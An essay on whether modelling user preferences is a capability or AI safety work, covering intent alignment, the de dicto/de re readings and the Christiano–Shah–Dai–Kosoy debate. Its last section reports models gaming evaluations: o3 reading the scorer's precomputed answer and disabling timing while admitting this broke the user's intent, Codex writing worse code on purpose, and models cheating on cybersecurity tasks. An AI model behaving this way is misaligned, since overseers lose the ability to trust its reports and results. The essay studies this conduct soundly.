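# Whether modelling user preferences is a capability or a part of AI safety

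## What a preference model is and why its classification matters

A preference model is any representation a computer system can use to predict what a person would choose, approve of or want. Some are explicit, like a travel site's note that a customer likes aisle seats. Others are inside a neural network, like a video app's estimate of how long someone will watch the next clip. A user model is a model of one particular person, and often covers their knowledge, habits and history as well as their preferences.

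An AI assistant needs a preference model to be much use to anyone, but researchers disagree about how to classify the work of building one. Some count it as AI safety, the field concerned with keeping AI systems from doing harm, because they think a powerful machine that misreads people is dangerous. Others see it as ordinary product improvement, which companies pursue without prompting from safety researchers because customers like products that understand them. The disagreement is partly about words and partly about facts, which is easier to see with an example.

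### A flight to Lisbon

Suppose a woman asks an assistant to book the cheapest Friday flight to Lisbon. That flight leaves at 1 p.m., but she has a meeting at 2 p.m. that day. She does not mention the meeting, though it is in her calendar, which the assistant can read.

The assistant may fail to infer that she needs a later flight and book the one o'clock, which is a failure of knowledge. It may infer her need but pass over the cheapest evening flight for a more expensive one that pays it a commission, which is a failure of motivation. Or it may choose the right evening flight but enter the wrong Friday, which is a failure of execution. A better user model fixes only the failure of knowledge. It would not prevent the wrong date, and an assistant seeking the commission could use it to estimate how much extra she will pay without complaint. She may never notice the commission, since she still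 gets to her meeting and to Lisbon.

*How Systems Treat Intent* (Ram, Kumaran and colleagues, 2026), a review of 198 papers on interactive AI systems, separates three ways in which a request can leave a detail open. The user may have a definite answer in mind but not have conveyed it, as with the meeting. She may not care, as with the choice between row 14 and row 15. Or she may not have decided, as with whether saving forty euros is worth a stopover, and will form a view only when she sees the options. A preference model can be right or wrong about the meeting, but she has no preference about the stopover yet, so the sensible course is to show her both flights.

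### Six things a system might follow

"What a person wants" is ambiguous. The standard list of its meanings comes from the philosopher Iason Gabriel's *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), which distinguishes six targets at which designers might aim an AI system. The grocery order example in the right-hand column is not from the paper.

| Target | What the system does | A man's grocery order |
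|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What he tells it to do | He types "10 kg bananas" by mistake, and ten kilos arrive |
| Expressed intentions | What he means it to do | It works out that he meant ten bananas |
| Revealed preferences | What his behaviour shows he prefers | It adds crisps, because he buys them every week |
| Informed preferences | What he would want if he were rational and informed | It drops a cereal whose new recipe contains nuts; he is allergic and has not read the label |
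| Interests | What is best for him, objectively speaking | It leaves out the crisps, because his blood pressure is high |
| Values | What it morally ought to do, as an individual or society defines that | It will not claim a refund for eggs that arrived unbroken, though he would gain by it |

Gabriel finds a problem with nearly all of these targets. Literal obedience can give people what they asked for instead of what they wanted, as King Midas found. Intentions can be irrational, misinformed or malicious. Behaviour provides plenty of data, but people choose things that harm them, hold preferences about how others should live, and lower their hopes to fit hard circumstances. Behaviour also reveals little about situations that people rarely face, such as emergencies. Using informed preferences removes mistakes caused by ignorance, but a well-informed person can still want to hurt someone.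 Using interests reduces that problem, though theft may be in a person's interest. Gabriel favours principles that combine several of the targets, and thinks the hard problem is finding principles that people with different moral beliefs can all accept as fair.

Preference models fit some rows of the table much better than others. They fit revealed preferences best, since a prediction about choices can be checked against choices. They can also capture intentions, and Gabriel argues that an advanced system may need a robust grasp of a person's preferences and values to follow even a plain intention, because people leave so much of what they mean unsaid. They fit interests and values less well. A perfect forecast of what the man will buy does not show whether he should buy it, and Gabriel argues on this ground that no amount of learning from people's existing choices can by itself make an AI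 system ethical.

Practitioners have tended to overlook the difference between preferences and values. *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) describes a working assumption in the field that preferences are concrete manifestations of values, so that aligning a machine with preferences also aligns it with values. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) reports an emerging consensus that revealed preferences, at least, are not enough, because a person may click on a link without benefiting from it or endorsing it. There is less agreement on what should replace them. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) criticises Gabriel's account of values as too vague to build with, and proposes to define values as the criteria people use in choosing that are not merely means to something else. If that definition works, a system could learn about people's values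 by asking which criteria lay behind their choices. This would bring modelling preferences closer to modelling values, though a gap would remain because people's criteria can also be mistaken.

### User modelling before AI safety

People were building user models to make computers easier to use long before anyone connected them with AI risk. In *User Modeling via Stereotypes*, Rich (1979) observed that a good librarian recommends different books about China to a child, a tourist and a scholar. Her program, Grundy, recommended novels. It asked new users to describe themselves in a few words, and certain words, or a first name, triggered "stereotypes", which were sets of guesses about a kind of person, with a confidence rating for each guess. The name John, for example, triggered the stereotype for men, which included a liking for fast plots and a dislike of romance. Rich relied on inference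 because psychologists had found that people describe their own minds poorly, and because people don't want to fill in long questionnaires.

She tried Grundy on 23 people. When it used its user models, they thought 102 of its suggestions looked good and 39 looked bad, a success rate of 72 per cent. For books picked at random, the figures were 54 and 60, or 47 per cent. The test was small, and it measured whether a book sounded appealing, not whether anyone went on to enjoy it. Still, the models clearly contained information about people's tastes. Grundy also revised them with use. The men who used it turned out to like philosophical novels and classics, so it weakened its association between men and suspense.

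In the 1990s, Microsoft Research applied probability theory to the problem. *The Lumière Project* (Horvitz, Breese and colleagues, 1998) describes a model that tracked a person's work in Excel and used pauses, undone actions and wandering through menus to estimate what the person was trying to do and whether help would be welcome. Before building it, the researchers tested whether people could do the job. Experts in a separate room watched a user's screen and typed advice, which the user believed came from an experimental help system. The experts could often work out the user's goal, but they were usually unsure of it, and bad advice misdirected users. The test also showed that a wrong model of a person can produce behaviour that seems to confirm it. Users took bad advice seriously and began experimenting with the features it mentioned, which led the experts to conclude that they had guessed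 right and give more of the same advice.

Microsoft shipped a descendant of Lumière in 1997 as the Office Assistant, an animated character in its Office software. The product covered thousands of possible goals but omitted much of Lumière's user model. It kept no lasting profile of the user, did not reason about the user's competence, considered only the most recent actions, and did not calculate whether the user wanted help.

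Recommender systems developed alongside this work and needed much less theory about the person. *GroupLens* (Resnick, Iacovou and colleagues, 1994) predicted how much a reader would like an article on Usenet, an early network of discussion groups, from the ratings of readers who had agreed with that reader before. *RecSys 20×20* (2026), a guide to the field's milestones, covers later systems such as Amazon's "customers who bought this also bought" and the Netflix Prize, which from 2006 offered a million dollars for a 10 per cent improvement in predicting film ratings and drew more than 20,000 teams. It also includes TikTok's main feed, where the product had become the prediction of what people would watch, based on watch time, replays, shares and likes.

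### A belief to consult or a goal to maximise

Preference models play two quite different roles in these systems, and arguments about their safety go wrong when the roles run together.

In one role the model is a belief that the system consults. The cleanest example is LookOut, a calendar helper described by Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999). LookOut read an incoming email and estimated the probability that the user would want to schedule something. Its classifier had learned from about a thousand messages, half of them relevant to the calendar. Then it either opened the calendar, asked the user, or did nothing. Horvitz derived the choice between acting and waiting from expected utility, the average value of an action's outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Write *p* for the probability that the user has the goal, *B* for what the user gains if the system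 acts on a goal that is really there, and *C* for what the user loses if it acts on one that is not. Acting beats waiting when

*pB* > (1 − *p*)*C*, that is, when *p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*).

If an unwanted interruption does three times as much harm as a welcome one does good, the system should interrupt only when the probability that the user will welcome it is above 75 per cent.

The preference model supplies only *p*. The system's designer or the user sets *B* and *C*. Two assistants with the same *p* could behave differently because one counts its commission as part of *B*. The Lisbon assistant's failure of motivation is of this kind, so improving *p* would not fix it.

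In the other role, the system's goal is to maximise the model's prediction. A feed that chooses items only by their predicted watch time works this way. So does reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual method of training chatbots, in which developers fit a reward model to people's comparisons of outputs and then train the chatbot to score well on it.

A preference model's errors cause occasional bad guesses when a system uses the model only to predict what users want. They do more damage when the system maximises the model's score, because it tends to find exactly the cases where the score is wrong. Gabriel gives the example of a boat-racing game, CoastRunners, in which an AI agent trained to collect points went in circles and never finished the race. That score came from the game rather than from a model of anyone's wishes, but a reward model also produces a score, and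 Gabriel warns that even an "almost" right proxy can have a disastrous optimum. A claim that better preference models make AI safer therefore needs to specify whether the model is used for prediction or as the score to maximise. Greater accuracy helps in both roles but leaves different problems unsolved in each.

### Capability, safety and alignment

Quanta Magazine's *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?* (2022) describes an old Lisp computer with a command called DWIM, for "Do What I Mean". When a user typed it after an error, the computer guessed at the intended command, and surprisingly often it guessed right. The column calls this a microcosm of AI alignment, but DWIM was also a convenience feature, which shows why it is hard to classify preference modelling as either safety or capability.

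Capability means what a system can do or find out when someone directs it to. Safety concerns harm from any source. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) divides technical safety work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI of broadly human-level ability, into misuse and misalignment. Work on misuse aims to keep malicious people away from dangerous capabilities, while work on misalignment addresses problems in the system's own conduct. Alignment concerns what a system aims at. Its narrowest common version, intent alignment, means that a system is trying to do what its operator wants. This definition follows the researcher Paul Christiano.

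Safety and alignment overlap, but they are not the same. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) argues that an aligned AGI would create a substantial risk of catastrophe, because it would serve people who want to cause one, and that many current alignment techniques plausibly add to this risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists reliability challenges alongside loss of control among the risks from malfunctions. A wrong date on a plane ticket is trivial, but the same error in a hospital would be a safety problem even if nothing were wrong with the system's aims.

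Capability does not exclude either of them. In *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021), Gabriel and Vafa Ghazavi write of "the capability to understand human preferences" and in the same sentence suggest that it may be an important stepping stone towards alignment. This seems right. To call something a capability is to describe what it enables, and to call it safety work is to make a claim about its effects or its purpose. Both can be true of one piece of research, so the choice in the usual phrasing, capability *or* safety, is partly a false one. Four questions remain once it is set aside:

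1. Definition: is knowing what someone wants part of being aligned with them, or only something an aligned system makes use of?
2. Cause: do better models of people lower the risk of harm, and which harm?
3. Counterfactual: would companies do the work anyway, without safety researchers or safety money?
4. Hazard: does an accurate model of a person create dangers of its own?

The answers to the four questions are largely independent. Someone may think that spotting the 2 p.m. meeting is not part of alignment, but that it prevents a good deal of harm and that travel companies will pay for it. That person has good reason to welcome the research but little reason to fund it from a safety budget. Someone else may include knowledge in the definition of alignment and still worry about what a seller could do with it. People who argue only about the label can disagree for a long time without finding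 out which of the four questions they answer differently.

### What turns on the answers

The classification has practical consequences because institutions treat safety and capability research differently. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) observes that companies and nations often compete on capabilities, while research on managing risks is often in everyone's interest, at least where it does not touch sensitive intellectual property. Its more than 100 contributors, from 13 countries, hope to inform research funding and to encourage competitors to share information. Work classed as safety therefore has a claim on safety funding and a presumption in favour of publication. If the work is actually a competitive capability, that funding pays for something the market would have supplied, and publication gives the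 method to every competitor, including careless ones.

Preference modelling fits under both safety and capability. The same document lists measuring and preventing sycophancy as a priority. Sycophancy is the habit some AI models have of telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or the users' own interests. To detect it, a researcher has to distinguish what pleases a user from what serves that user, which takes some model of both. But a company would also want the model of what pleases users to keep customers on its app.

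Company reports raise the same problem. A developer might announce that its assistant now catches appointments the user didn't mention nine times in ten, up from six. This helps customers and prevents some bad bookings, but the figure doesn't measure whether the assistant would take the commission. If the developer counts the improvement as safety progress, it should say which harm the improvement reduces and how. If it also wants credit for extra effort, it should show that it wouldn't have done the same work anyway for paying customers.

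## Knowing what a person wants and trying to provide it

Paul Christiano, who defined intent alignment, made the best-known argument that knowing what someone wants isn't part of being aligned with them. In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018), he calls an AI system A aligned with an operator H when A "is trying to do what H wants it to do". The definition doesn't mention knowing what H wants, and Christiano defends the omission.

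### Christiano's argument

Laid out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. A system is aligned with a person if it is trying to do what that person wants.
2. Trying is a matter of motive. Someone can try hard and still fail, through ignorance or lack of skill.
3. Learning more about a person adds to a system's knowledge and leaves its motive as it was.
4. So a system that understands people better may be a better assistant, but it is not a more aligned one.

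Step 1 is a choice of definition, so it could be unhelpful but not false. Christiano had earlier used "the alignment problem" for the task of building AI that shares human values, which included work on clarifying what those values are. Arbital, an online reference associated with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), used "alignment" more broadly still, for the whole subject of making advanced AI produce good outcomes. Christiano objected that a definition this wide might include any work that makes an AI better at predicting the world, since better predictions tend to lead to better outcomes. By the same reasoning, developing faster chips would count as alignment research. Classifying preference modelling as either alignment or capability requires a definition that leaves some work outside alignment.

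For step 2, Christiano relies on a comparison with a human assistant who is doing their best. Such an assistant may misunderstand an instruction, know too little about the world to foresee a side effect, or know too little about the employer to realise that the employer would mind it. We would still say the assistant is on the employer's side. Christiano even allows that an aligned AI might build an unaligned one by mistake, so a system could meet his definition perfectly and still cause a catastrophe.

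The argument depends mostly on step 3. The step is plainly true when everything else stays fixed, since telling a devoted assistant that the employer is allergic to nuts does not make the assistant more devoted. It is harder to apply to how engineers make AI systems. When developers train a chatbot on human ratings, the same adjustments to the network can change both what it predicts about people and what it does with the predictions. Step 3 can therefore be used to classify the effects of research, but not whole research projects. One training run may improve both knowledge and motive, and on Christiano's definition only the change in motive is a gain in alignment.

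He concedes that it may not be meaningful to ask whether an assistant is aligned with H if it is too limited to recognise or communicate with H. A program that reads handwritten digits is useful, but it isn't trying to help anybody. It seems to follow that a system needs some representation of a person's wants before it can try to satisfy them. A crude preference model would then be necessary for alignment, even if refining it didn't make the system more aligned.

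### Apples and oranges

The phrase "trying to do what H wants" has two readings. On the *de dicto* reading, A aims to do whatever H wants, under that description. On the *de re* reading, H wants some particular thing, and A is trying to do that thing. In Christiano's example, A believes that H likes apples and goes to the shop to buy some, but H prefers oranges. A is trying to do what H wants *de dicto* but not *de re*, because H wants oranges and A is not trying to get any.

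He intends the *de dicto* reading and so counts the apple buyer as aligned. He grants that the *de re* reading is also defensible. On that reading a good preference model is part of alignment, since a system that is wrong about which fruit the person wants can't be aiming to buy that fruit. He preferred the narrower notion for practical reasons, since the wider one includes many problems that he thought were less urgent and likely to need quite different techniques.

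Under the *de dicto* reading, an assistant is still responsible for finding out what H wants. Christiano adds that an aligned system would also try to clarify H's preferences in the way H wants. It would decide whether to ask about the fruit by considering how much the choice matters to H, how confident it already is and how annoying the question would be, much as Horvitz's calendar helper weighed interrupting against waiting. It might get this wrong too, for instance by failing to see that H would have welcomed a question.

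Trying to learn what someone wants is a matter of alignment, while succeeding is a matter of competence, so a badly timed flight to Lisbon could be a failure of either. If the assistant overlooked the user's two o'clock meeting because the calendar entry was cryptic, its ignorance was innocent. But if it never opened the calendar because nothing in its training disposed it to care whether the flight suited her, its ignorance came from its motives. A better user model would then correct the ignorance but leave the motives unchanged.

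### Two ways of dividing the problem

In a comment under Christiano's post, the AI researcher Rohin Shah presented the definition as a motivation–competence split. It divides the larger problem into building a system that is trying to do what we want and making that system competent enough to succeed.

Researchers had more often divided the problem into definition and optimisation. They would first define the behaviour they wanted, typically as a utility function, a numerical score for how good each outcome is, and then work out how to build a system that achieves a high score. Under this older division, getting human preferences right is the whole of the first task, and any error becomes part of the machine's goal. In Shah's split, by contrast, knowledge of preferences is one skill among many that a well-meaning system can improve as it goes along.

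Shah gave several reasons for preferring the newer division. A slightly wrong definition can be disastrous once a system maximises it, like Gabriel's "almost" right proxy, whereas Shah expected a well-meaning system's ignorance to usually cause smaller problems. The newer division also allows a person and a machine to talk during the work. And people already seem to manage the motivation part. Shah could imagine a person sincerely trying to help him, but not one who could calculate the best possible behaviour for his goals.

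Shah also listed drawbacks. "Trying" is an informal notion that lacks the exact theory available for utility maximisers. Many researchers would also argue that any sufficiently intelligent system will eventually behave like a maximiser, which would bring back the old problems. He did not find that argument compelling.

The computer scientist Wei Dai later pointed out another drawback. A good utility function could in principle go into any optimiser, but motivation and competence are harder to separate. Suppose engineers solve motivation by building a perfect imitation of a person who wants to help H. To make it more competent, they give it a superintelligent machine that answers questions, and the imitation carelessly asks one that makes the machine start a destructive search. It is unclear whether the combined system failed in motive or in competence. Shah at first blamed the imitation's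 competence, then said that the combined system had no single motive for the split to describe. Christiano answered that the system was not aligned in situations where the imitation would ask such questions, and Shah eventually roughly agreed. But this makes alignment depend on circumstances, and a lack of knowledge can lead a system into circumstances where it is no longer aligned.

### Telling the two apart from outside

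Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, distinguishes capability from alignment without using the word "trying". In *What is the alignment problem?* (2022), he says that a system is capable if it could do the intended task, and aligned if it does the task as well as it could. A system that fails at the task has a capability problem, an alignment problem, or both. One of his everyday examples of misalignment is a computer that restarts without saving a file, even though it was able to save it.

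To show that a system is misaligned, one has to prove that it could have done what it didn't do, which is generally difficult. Leike gives the example of a customer service representative who doesn't answer a question. The representative may not know the answer, or their employer may have forbidden them to give it, but the caller hears the same thing either way. Leike cites OpenAI's analysis of Codex, its code-writing model, as an attempt at such a proof.

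The representative's case also shows that alignment is always with somebody. An employee who keeps quiet because the company told them to is serving the company well. Likewise, an assistant that picks the flight earning a commission may be aligned with the travel site that built it.

The three Lisbon failures can be classified as follows, assuming that the assistant is meant to serve the traveller and made a fair attempt to learn her plans.

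| Failure | *De dicto* reading | *De re* reading | Leike's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses the meeting and books the 1 p.m. flight | Aligned | Not aligned | Capability problem |
| Knows about the meeting but picks a dearer evening flight for the commission | Not aligned | Not aligned | Alignment problem |
| Chooses the right flight but enters the wrong Friday | Aligned | Aligned | Capability problem |

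The readings differ only over the missed meeting, which is also the only failure that a better user model would fix. The dispute about whether preference modelling is alignment *by definition* is only about that row.

### A nephew, a con artist and a genie

Suppose a man moves in with his elderly aunt to look after her. He is devoted to her but knows almost nothing about her, and for a month he cooks dishes she has hated since childhood. On Christiano's definition, he is fully aligned with her. On the *de re* reading, he is less aligned with her, at least about food, than an indifferent nurse who has read her file. That is an odd thing to say about him, which counts in favour of the *de dicto* reading. Yet his devotion won't protect her if he also doesn't know which of her medicines clash. The case supports distinguishing alignment from knowledge of what a person wants, but it also shows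 that ignorance can do as much damage as ill will.

Even thorough knowledge of a person does not seem to be enough to make someone try to help them. A con artist knows that his victim is lonely and proud, which of her children she misses, and how much money she can part with before she consults a lawyer. His user model is nearly perfect, and improving it makes her worse off.

Some philosophers suspect that understanding and good motives are less separable than this. Peter Railton points to evidence that psychopaths have cognitive deficits, which suggests a possible link between intelligence and moral thinking. If the link is deep, a superhumanly intelligent machine might see for itself that a foolish or cruel goal wasn't worth pursuing. But two things that tend to go together can still be distinct, and one con artist who understands what people want without trying to provide it is enough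 to show that these are. How often machines would combine his knowledge with his motives is an empirical question that can't be settled by definition.

Rob Bensinger's essay *The genie knows but doesn't care* (2013) applies the point to superintelligence. Someone asks a genie to fulfil their values and ends up in a heap of ashes. A superintelligent genie would be smart enough to understand the wish and powerful enough to grant it, and nobody built this one to hate the wisher. Bensinger argues that the genie understood the wish but had no goal of fulfilling it in the sense the wisher meant.

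Richard Loosemore, among others, had argued that dangerous misunderstandings are self-limiting. He thought an AI so confused that it took "maximize human pleasure" to mean putting everyone on a dopamine drip would be confused about much else, and so would never become powerful. Bensinger replied that the danger does not come from confusion, because a superintelligence may fully understand a person's values without having them as its goals. Nate Soares likewise writes in *The Value Learning Problem* that such a machine would act as its makers programmed it, which may fit their intentions poorly.

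Bensinger objects to the idea that programmers could tell a machine to adopt their real values once it is clever enough to work them out. They have to write that instruction into an early version of the machine that does not yet understand it, using criteria that they only partly understand themselves. By the time the machine can work out what they really meant, it is already deciding what to do by the criteria they actually wrote. He grants that code that made a machine care about their true intentions would solve the problem, but the difficulty is in writing that code.

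One reader of Bensinger's essay objected that software gets better at doing what people mean with every generation, and that an AI prone to silly autocorrect errors could hardly improve itself into a superintelligence. Others replied that a program can predict accurately and still act wrongly. For example, a program that moves a tennis racket could calculate the ball's path perfectly but, because of one misplaced instruction, always swing the racket out of the way. Getting better at predicting the ball's path would never make it hit the ball. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, added that such a flaw may stay hidden while a system is weak. An AI whose makers reward it by pressing a button might behave well for as long as it couldn't outwit them, and would have a reason to tell them that the button had made it moral.

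The essay predates today's language models and describes programmers writing a goal by hand. A chatbot acquires both its tendencies and its grasp of language in training, and developers can train its behaviour as well as its knowledge. Researchers in MIRI's circle have argued that contact with the world corrects false beliefs but not unwanted preferences. Critics answer that training corrects whatever developers choose to score, including preferences. If the critics are right, developers can work directly on making a system care about what people want. The genie still shows that understanding doesn't guarantee caring, but not that caring will usually be missing from a system that learned its understanding and its preferences in the same training.

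### Whether the excluded problems matter less

Calling a problem "competence" can make it sound like one to solve later. Wei Dai complained that the split had this effect on problems he considered crucial, such as helping people understand their own values and defending those values against manipulation by other AI systems. He also described ways a well-meaning AI could do harm. It might give people power faster than their moral development could keep up, offer them pastimes far more addictive than today's video games, or come up with moral arguments that were wrong but extremely persuasive.

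Shah replied that a well-motivated system would easily realise that it ought to help people understand their values, and that it ought to avoid irreversible, high-impact actions in the meantime. He was less hopeful about defending people against manipulation, which needs great competence, but thought that problem was further off. Dai answered that realising one should help is easier than helping. He also doubted that a system could recognise an irreversible, high-impact action without already knowing much about what people value. Almost every action rules out some others, and someone who believes that only preventing future suffering matters may see a year spent on anything else as an irreversible loss.

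This seems to me the strongest point in the exchange, because a machine can't be careful about what matters to people without some idea of what that is. If Dai is right, a machine with good motives needs a fair amount of preference modelling before those motives protect anyone, so this part of competence can't be left until later.

Shah also hoped that people might agree to hold back technologies that could corrupt their values until they understood the risks better. Dai pointed out that the same hope would make the problem of motivation less urgent too, since people could agree to hold back AI until they had solved it.

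Christiano wrote that it is bad to use a definition to raise or lower the standing of research, and conceded that he shouldn't have described the excluded problems as less urgent. He kept the distinction because he thinks the problems differ in kind and wants to compare their importance openly. Shah was also willing to use the distinction without suggesting that work on competence can wait. By the end, nobody in the discussion was defending the inference from "this isn't alignment" to "this matters less", although people still make it when they argue about preference modelling.

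### Whether a badly mistaken system is still trying

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on the theory of alignment, doubts that the notion of trying is clear enough to support this distinction. Her example is inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), in which a system infers a person's reward function from their behaviour. Suppose the system makes poor assumptions about human behaviour and infers an entirely wrong reward. Is it still aligned, because it is trying to do what the user wants and is only wrong about what that is? If so, how can we distinguish a system that is wrong about what someone wants from one that is pursuing something unrelated to them?

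In her sharper version, a designer gives a program a symbol that stands, by definition, for whatever the user truly wants, and has it maximise the symbol's expected value. The program is then trying to do what the user wants, *de dicto*, whatever it does. But unless the designer also builds in sensible assumptions about how evidence bears on the symbol, the program could do anything, and any disaster it caused would count as an innocent mistake.

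Shah replied that the IRL system as she described it would not be aligned, though he acknowledged some fuzziness. He thought it is usually fairly clear whether a system is trying to help, given full information about the case. He added that it would be hard to call a system aligned if it can predict that the user would say no to an irreversible action and takes that action anyway.

The test does separate some cases. An IRL system that infers a reward function once and then pursues it however much the user protests is no longer guided by the user's wishes. A system that treats the protest as evidence and changes course has a much better claim to be trying to provide what the user wants, and assistance games build this openness to correction into their mathematics. The test is less useful for Kosoy's program with the symbol, which might take every protest into account and draw an absurd conclusion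 from it. To exclude that program, we have to require that a system learn about people in a halfway reasonable way before it counts as trying to serve them, which makes a requirement about preference learning part of the definition of alignment itself. The boundary between motive and competence is therefore unclear, and preference modelling can't be assigned wholly to either.

Kosoy would rather replace the notion than repair it. She wants researchers to specify how a system learns, state their assumptions about the world, and prove a limit on how much worse the system will do than an ideal one. Shah doubted that anyone could find assumptions that are both realistic and strong enough for such a proof.

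### Whether there is an intent to follow

A more recent objection is that people and companies rarely have one coherent intent. For example, a manager wants code that runs fast and is easy to maintain, but has never thought about how much of one to give up for the other. To carry out the request, an AI has to settle the trade-off in a way the manager would endorse, and notice when a request would have consequences the manager would hate. The more of this it does, the closer it comes to acting on what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer, an ideal that Yudkowsky called coherent extrapolated volition. If it does less, its guesses will eventually diverge from its developers' wishes, and the critics see no stable position between these two outcomes.

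They illustrate this with a disgruntled programmer who takes over the official channel for giving an AI instructions. If the AI ignores him, it is relying on its own idea of what the developers really want. If it obeys him, it evidently doesn't care very much what the developers want.

Seth Herd, whose work the critics cite, agrees that people have few long-term intentions, so aligning a machine with them makes little sense. He has in mind alignment with short-term intentions, where the machine follows instructions as the person giving them meant them. The critics respond that the hijacked channel is a short-term problem. Christiano's views have moved closer to Herd's. He told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that he used to think an AI would need to understand exactly what humans want over the very long term. He now thinks a system may only need to respect people's short-term preferences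 well enough.

The objection applies to only part of the case of the woman flying to Lisbon. She is undecided about the stopover, but she certainly intends to get to Lisbon in time for her meeting, so an assistant still has plenty of intent to follow. It is misleading, however, to call the assistant's choice about the stopover a matter of competence, because if it doesn't ask her, it has to decide by some principle that its designers chose.

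### Estimating wants and deciding what counts as one

Christiano's post lists "understanding what humans want" among the problems that differ from alignment, but it also says that clarifying "what H wants", so that it could guide an AI's behaviour, is part of the alignment problem. These statements seem to conflict, but they are consistent if they concern different work. Finding out that a man buys crisps every week is estimation, which on the *de dicto* reading is a matter of competence. Deciding whether his assistant should serve his habits, his considered judgement or his health is a choice among the targets that Gabriel distinguished, and it determines what the assistant will be trying to do. Most of what companies call personalisation is estimation, while much of the philosophical writing on preferences concerns the choice of target.

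This distinction does not establish how much harm ignorance does. Shah expects well-meaning mistakes to be mostly small, but that is a forecast, and it may depend on how much work people hand over. In an interview with Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano compared misaligned AI to a workforce with ten bad employees for every human being, which people could no longer easily fire. Ten devoted employees per person who all shared one misunderstanding could also do great damage, but they would want to hear about it and would help correct it. That is a good reason to put motive first, provided that someone notices the misunderstanding in time.

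Researchers can often find out whether an assistant didn't know what the user wanted or wasn't trying to provide it by giving it the missing information and repeating the task. In the Lisbon example, they would tell the assistant about the meeting and have it book again. If it now chooses the cheapest evening flight, the first booking was probably wrong because the assistant didn't know about the meeting. If it chooses the flight that pays a commission, a better model of the user's preferences would not have helped her.

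## Models that recognise an intention and act against it

Codex was a language model that OpenAI had trained further on public Python code. One version powered GitHub Copilot, which completes programs as people type them. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) examined whether Codex was aligned with its users, an analysis Leike cited as an attempt to prove that a system could have done what it didn't do. They found it unclear whether a program that predicts text has intentions in the sense Christiano's definition requires, so they wrote a test that doesn't refer to what the model is trying to do.

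### The Codex test

A model is intent misaligned with a user, on this test, if there is some case in which:

1. it outputs B although the user would prefer A;
2. it is capable of outputting A; and
3. it is capable of telling situations where the user wants A from situations where the user wants B.

The conditions require that the model could have produced A, which rules out failures of skill. They also require that it can tell the situations apart, which rules out failures to understand the user, so a model that meets all the conditions already models the user's preferences well enough for the case in hand.

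Here, a model counts as capable of a task if researchers can get it to do the task by rewording the prompt, training it on a little extra data, or editing the network directly, as long as the technique draws out an ability the model already had.

Chen and colleagues took 158 programming problems and wrote subtly wrong solutions to 30 of them. The solutions contained common bugs, such as counting one step too many, that let a program run but give a wrong answer. They had Codex solve each problem after reading three worked examples, either correct or buggy. Codex wrote worse programs after the buggy examples than after the correct ones, which showed that it was capable of better work. Telling it to write correct code even if the earlier code had bugs helped only a little. The gap widened as the models got larger.

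Codex's training may explain the widening gap. It rewarded the model for continuing a file as its author probably would have, and a careless programmer's next function is likely to be careless too. A larger model is presumably better at detecting what kind of programmer it is imitating. If so, Codex's more accurate modelling of programmers made it less useful to them.

The argument has some gaps. Chen and colleagues did not test their assumption that a little extra training would teach Codex to recognise the instruction to write correct code. The buggy examples may also have simply confused the model, so that it could no longer write good code after reading them. Chen and colleagues thought this unlikely to matter much, because the code Codex was trained on contains plenty of bugs.

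A more general objection is that one unmet wish doesn't prove misalignment. The test requires only "some case", and almost any system will at some point fail a user when it could have done better. Read literally, the test counts an assistant as misaligned if it serves its user well ten thousand times and then gives one lazy answer. An assistant that refuses to write a blackmail letter would also count as misaligned, because it knows the user wants the letter and could write it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that their definition has "various problems and subtleties". The definition describes a single failure well. To judge a whole system, one would also have to know how often it fails like this, whether its failures tend in a particular direction, and what happens when the user objects.

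Nobody had trained Codex to be helpful, so its unhelpfulness is not very surprising. Chen and colleagues suggested RLHF as a remedy, and developers have since used it on nearly every chatbot. The question is more interesting for models trained this way.

### Cheating with the rules in view

METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do, encountered this problem in 2025 while evaluating OpenAI's o3 on programming and AI research tasks. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* describes a task in which o3 had to write very fast code, whose output was checked against a known correct answer. o3's code searched the running software for the answer that the scoring program had already computed, and returned that. It also disabled the mechanism that would have measured its real running time.

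METR showed o3 its own plan and asked ten times whether the plan adhered to the user's intention, and o3 answered "no" every time. METR sees this as a difference from older cases of reward hacking. Ignorance could explain why the CoastRunners agent went round in circles, since it had no concept of a boat race, but it can't explain o3's behaviour.

METR then added different instructions to one of the tasks, ran each version 20 times, and counted how often o3's first response set out a plan to cheat. Telling o3 to solve the task in the intended way, not to cheat, or not to reward hack made almost no difference, and most runs still produced such a plan. When another version presented the work as helping scientists whose research had real consequences, o3 planned to cheat in 14 of 20 runs. METR admits that this scenario was contrived and that o3 could probably tell.

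The result is stronger than the one for Codex, because the instructions left little doubt about what the user wanted. But it doesn't apply to everything o3 did. On one large set of tasks, o3 cheated in only 0.7 per cent of runs. Cheating was more than 43 times as common on a second set, perhaps because o3 could read the whole scoring program. On some tasks, o3 reliably answered that its exploit was what the user intended. METR suggests that models may treat certain tasks as games in which part of the challenge is to find an unconventional solution. These failures look like misreadings of the user's intention, and a better model of the user might have prevented them.

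METR asked o3 about the plan after o3 had made it, and a model might be able to condemn a plan without having applied that judgement while forming it. METR has partial evidence against this from a pilot with OpenAI, in which it read some of the reasoning that o3 had written out before answering. o3 discussed the exploits there as well, so it didn't use them by accident. But thinking about how to exploit a scoring program is a little different from thinking that the user would object.

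Later work with more models found more mixed results. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three different prompts and audited all 1,518 runs. Without special instructions, models often searched the internet for published solutions. The harshest prompt listed the forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. Stricter prompting reduced the cheating rate from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent, a much larger effect than METR had seen, although four of the models cheated more.

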